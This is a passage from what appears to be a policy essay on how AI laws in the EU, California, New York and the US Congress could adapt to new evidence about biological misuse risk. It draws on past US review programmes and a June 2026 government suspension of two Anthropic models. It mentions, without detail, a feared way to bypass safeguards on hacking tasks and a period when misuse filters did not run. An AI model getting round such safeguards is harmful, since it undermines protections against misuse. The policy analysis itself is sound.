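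| Power to amend technical details | A regulator's decision | The regulator can change only what the statute lets it | The computing threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| Standards outside the statute | A new edition of a code or standard | The companies it covers may have too much say in it | The EU's Code of Practice for AI models |

An expiry clause needs particular care because legislators often fail to agree on a replacement. During a deadlock, the public loses a protection if a safety duty expires, and users regain access if an emergency ban does. In June 2026, a draft bill in the US Congress would have stopped states from enforcing some AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The states would have regained that power when the three years ended unless Congress acted again.

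### Planned adaptation, and why it is rare

Governments have promised for decades to keep old rules up to date. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, checked how often US agencies do this. They used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes in which the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule from scratch and makes a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

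The researchers found 32 initiatives that seemed promising, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They dropped more than half because they couldn't confirm that the initiatives had happened or had changed anything substantial. Six of those dropped were promises to review rules every two, three or five years. Other programmes changed rules without gathering evidence, or gathered evidence without changing rules. The road safety agency, for instance, published a series of studies of its past rules, but its staff knew of no case where a study had led to a change. Only five of the 32 initiatives both gathered evidence and changed rules.

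The most developed of the five was the review of air pollution standards. Congress required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to reassess the science on each major pollutant every five years. It also paid for a ten-year research programme on airborne particles, timed to inform the reviews. Early rules had targeted visible black smoke. Once studies showed that smaller particles did more harm, the EPA changed what it measured, first to particles under 10 micrometres across and later to those under 2.5. The reviews tightened some standards and relaxed others. However, the EPA often missed the five-year deadline and began several reviews only after someone sued.

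In air safety, by contrast, an accident starts the review. The National Transportation Safety Board has investigators ready to go to any civil air accident. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on some DC-10 aircraft and critics accused the regulator of resisting the board's advice. The authorities have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule, and Congress or another outside body usually had to impose that separation.

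McCray and colleagues suggested several reasons why agencies don't review their rules voluntarily. Changing a rule can make an agency look weak, and reviewing old rules takes money away from writing new ones. Companies may prefer a poor but stable rule to a better one that disrupts their plans, while campaign groups may fear that companies will outspend them whenever a rule is reopened. These explanations are partly conjecture, since the study was a first survey, but they suggest that a review clause without funding, a deadline and someone able to enforce it will often achieve nothing.

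A five-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. Anthropic released three versions of its flagship model between June and November 2026. The accident board is a better example to follow, but aircraft crashes are visible and happen often enough to learn from. Biological misuse is rare and may leave no trace, so AI investigators would have to study near misses, such as the eleven months in which Anthropic's filters did not run on its contractor platforms.

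### The EU, California and New York

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which includes the risk of helping people make biological weapons. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Most of the detail on these duties is in a voluntary Code of Practice. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting of its *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign the Code can use the chapter to show that they comply with the Act.

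California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to follow SB 53 closely, takes effect in January 2027.

| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a new look at risk | A material change in the model, its use or the evidence; for the most capable models, generally six months | A new or substantially modified model; a yearly review of the company's framework | Much as in California |
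| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who can change which developers the law covers | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or member governments object | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | The legislature; a new state office can add detail through rules |
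| What a company must do if it loosens its framework | Record the change and the reason, and give the EU's AI Office the new version within five business days | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Much as in California |

The EU Code is the most specific about reassessment. Before releasing a model, a company must tell the AI Office why it considers the model's risks acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions in which that argument would no longer hold. The company must update its report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model gains new tools, if there is a serious incident or near miss, or if better tests cast doubt on the old results. These rules come close to turning the company's reasoning into an if-then commitment that a regulator can check.

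None of the three laws sets its own biological capability threshold. California's law defines catastrophic risk by the harm from a single incident (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage) and lets each company decide which AI capabilities would create that risk. The EU Code also has companies define their own risk tiers. So Anthropic did not need approval from a legislature or regulator when it reworded CB-2.

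California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the company can avoid this by changing the framework first and publishing a justification. Vague promises also carry less risk of a fine than precise ones. The EU has stronger rules, at least on paper, because the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risk whatever their frameworks say. However, the Commission could not fine developers for failing to do so until August 2026.

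The incident rules would miss some of the most useful evidence because they mostly cover actual harm, serious security breaches and models that escape control. Anthropic's contractor gap would probably not have counted as an incident, because nobody found any clear misuse. Under the EU Code, a discovery like that could still require an updated risk report, since it weakens the company's case for release. But the company has a "reasonable" time to write the update, and the five business days begin only after that.

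The EU's power to amend technical details has limits too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the developer of ESM3, a protein-design model, ought to have the Act's systemic-risk duties, but finds the wording ambiguous about whether it does. Training ESM3 took about a tenth of the computing power at which the Act presumes systemic risk. The Commission can lower that threshold, and it can designate a model below it as a systemic risk. Neither power helps if a specialised biology model isn't "general-purpose", because that term is in the statute itself, and the Commission can interpret it but not rewrite it.

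Computing power is a poor guide to biological danger. A report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, proposed two triggers, one based on what a model can do and the other on how it performs in safety tests. Only models that reached the triggers would face the most expensive evaluations. The report acknowledged that safety tests are still being developed, so the second trigger would rely on immature methods.

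California has separated reviewing the evidence from changing the rules, as the successful US programmes did. Its Department of Technology must review the evidence each year, starting by January 2027, and recommend changes to the definitions of the models and developers that the law covers. But the legislature has no duty to act on the advice, so California could end up like the road safety agency, with good studies but unchanged rules.

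### GovAI's recommendations for the EU

In October, GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* identified three problems with the current arrangements. Regulators can't easily compare companies' biological evaluations, because the methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The evaluations focus on ordinary public release and cover other ways of offering a model less consistently. Regulators can also see little of how companies respond to worrying findings before or after release.

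GovAI made nine recommendations and gave priority to five areas. Companies should:

- evaluate the biological risks of their trusted-access programmes
- set up monitoring, escalation and incident reporting for biological risks after release
- report how well their safeguards work against biological misuse
- link each capability threshold to named responses
- report uplift in a standard format

Trusted access comes first because an evaluation of the public version may be a poor guide to what a vetted scientist, or a thief using the same account, could do. A useful evaluation would test the less restricted model, estimate how many unsuitable applicants the vetting would admit, and check whether monitoring would catch one who got in. The AI Office could then assess the risk of the whole programme. At present, a company could report excellent results for its public filter while most of the remaining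 biological risk came from a few hundred approved accounts.

Escalation means deciding in advance who must be told about a finding, how quickly, and who can restrict the model. Anthropic shared the first of its misuse cases with governments and other AI companies, but another company that found a similarly suspicious grant application might reasonably wonder whether it was serious enough to report. A rule could require companies to tell the AI Office within a few days if a user with relevant expertise got dangerous help that the safeguards should have blocked, even if nobody had been hurt. The rule would produce some false alarms, and companies would need a secure way to share the details.

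The fourth priority would make plans such as Anthropic's for CB-2 more specific. The fifth would help regulators compare companies that measure uplift against different baselines.

GovAI wrote the recommendations as ways to meet the Code's existing general requirements, but some need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The office has begun to build its own expertise. In February, it chose a consortium led by the research organisation FAR.AI to help monitor chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop the biological evaluations. GovAI also belongs to the consortium, so it has an interest in how much evaluation the office asks for. However, its complaint that results can't be compared matches what other reviewers have found.

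### What Congress is considering

The United States has no comparable federal law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to back a federal bill, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research organisation. She and the Republican Jay Obernolte published a draft in June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary on the bill, described the seven weeks between draft and introduction as fast for Congress. By early December, Trahan had revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and there were two competing proposals.

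Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how new evidence would lead to action:

| Bill | Who tests models | How government could respond |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Block a dangerous model; no binding federal safety standards |
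| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse the approval that a model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release, limit how fast capabilities grow, or issue an emergency halt |

MONITOR would put the burden of proof on the developer by requiring approval before a model is released. That suits a danger like CB-2, where the evidence is usually incomplete, but any delay in testing would also delay access for harmless users. FRONTIER would be less burdensome, but without binding standards a regulator might struggle to show why a particular model was too dangerous.

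The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most ways to respond. In November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) described it as "built to adapt as the technology changes". The regulator could revise standards without returning to Congress. The Act's emergency power is for "a serious and immediate danger", which may fit hacking better than biology. A finding that generalists with a model can match specialists is serious, but the harm, if it ever came, might be years away.

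Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost immediately. Anthropic would release about seven more versions of its flagship model in those 18 months if it kept up its 2026 pace.

SAFE also falls short by the standard of planned adaptation because the same government department would both test the models and decide whether to block them. Political pressure over a release could therefore affect the testing. The other two bills separate these jobs more. But if developers could choose and pay their own verifiers, lenient ones would attract more business, and a regulator would have to oversee the verifiers.

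*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that negotiators on an earlier Senate draft wanted to let the government block models and also give AI companies a duty of care, which is a general obligation to act reasonably. A duty of care can keep up with the evidence without amendment, because what counts as reasonable changes as companies learn more. But a court may decide what was reasonable only after someone has been harmed. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, removing a source of experience with different rules.

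### The June 2026 suspension

The US government has shown that it can restrict a model within days of its release. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

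The concern was about cybersecurity rather than biology. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Greenberg Traurig, 2026) reports that Anthropic indicated officials were worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards on some hacking-related tasks. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* (Mitchell, 2026) explains that the company suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't verify users' nationality in real time. Older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

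In late June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos again, DW reported. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, but Newsday (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was available only to US organisations that the government had approved.

The episode shows that a government can restrict a hosted model within days and reverse the decision within weeks. The temporary loss of access was probably acceptable if officials had good reason to fear serious attacks. But export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners, were poorly suited to fixing a faulty safeguard, because a way around a filter works for Americans too. The order as written did not restrict American users, who lost access only because Anthropic could not distinguish them from foreign users.

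With a power designed for the purpose, officials could have required Anthropic to switch off hacking-related tasks, or send them to an older model, while it fixed the filter. Biologists and everyone else could have kept working. In a biological emergency, officials could similarly order Anthropic to restore a wider biology filter, like the one it used at the launch of Fable 5. The order could state the evidence needed to lift it and expire after, say, 30 days unless officials published a reason to renew it.

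### Acting too late or fixing the wrong rule

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose measures that don't work, while those that wait may be unprepared when a danger arrives. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* (2026) notes that the report, by more than 100 experts, makes no specific policy recommendations.

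The case for waiting starts from how little anyone can measure. The largest laboratory trial found no significant uplift, experts have misjudged both AI progress and its effects, and no accepted test shows when a model has reached CB-2. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's proposed federal framework because its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. A law that requires these evaluations and audits anyway may lead companies to perfect whatever test is available.

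Bad rules can also last, because companies that hire staff and build systems to comply with them then have a reason to defend them against change. Rules can miss their target from the start. *The Best AI Bill Congress Hasn't Introduced Yet*, an analysis of the June draft, points out that a well-funded developer without revenue could avoid the draft's heaviest duties. Any needless restriction on biology would harm researchers and patients, and an early law that proved foolish could make it harder to pass a good one later.

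Supporters of early action reply that the decisive test would be unethical, so a demand for proof could amount to waiting for an attack. Laws take time to pass and more time to take effect, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release if it turns out to be dangerous. The evidence also depends on companies, which own the models, choose most of the tests and decide what to publish. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that voluntary transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. If they are right, legislators who wait for better evidence without requiring anyone to produce it could know little more in two years than they do now.

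Both sides have a point, and the right choice depends partly on how long a mistaken rule would last. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting two years for evidence costs $2 billion if the danger is real, and that a rule costs $200 million a year if it isn't. A needless rule that lasted ten years would cost $2 billion, so acting early would be worthwhile only if the danger were more than 50% likely to be real. If a review removed the rule after two years, the rule would cost $400 million, and the cut-off would fall to about 17%. If the review slipped to five years, as the EPA's record suggests it might, the cut-off would rise to 33%. Someone who doubts the danger could therefore accept a rule that is easy to remove and reasonably oppose the same rule if it were permanent.

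Andrew Freedman took a similar view when he endorsed the FRONTIER Act. He runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, he warned against trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place". He wanted legislation soon that left technical judgement to verifiers who could update their methods.

Requirements to produce evidence are the easiest to justify early. Requiring developers to report near misses, keep test records and give outside evaluators a version of the model without safeguards is a fairly small burden if the danger proves small, and officials will find out sooner if it proves large. Mistaken restrictions on what biologists can ask a model do much more harm, so it makes sense to put the details of those restrictions in rules that a regulator can amend, while the statute sets the purpose, the review date and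 who must act on the findings.

Congress could also copy the particle research programme by paying for evidence before each review. Repeating the Active Site laboratory trial with current models is an obvious candidate. Legislators could agree in advance how to respond to each possible result, such as keeping the existing safeguards if 5% of novices with AI succeeded and requiring wider filters if 25% did.

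Open weights are the hardest case for this approach, because a government can't make a provisional decision about a model that people have already downloaded. A law could require the developer to host the model and let outsiders test it for a few months before publishing the weights.
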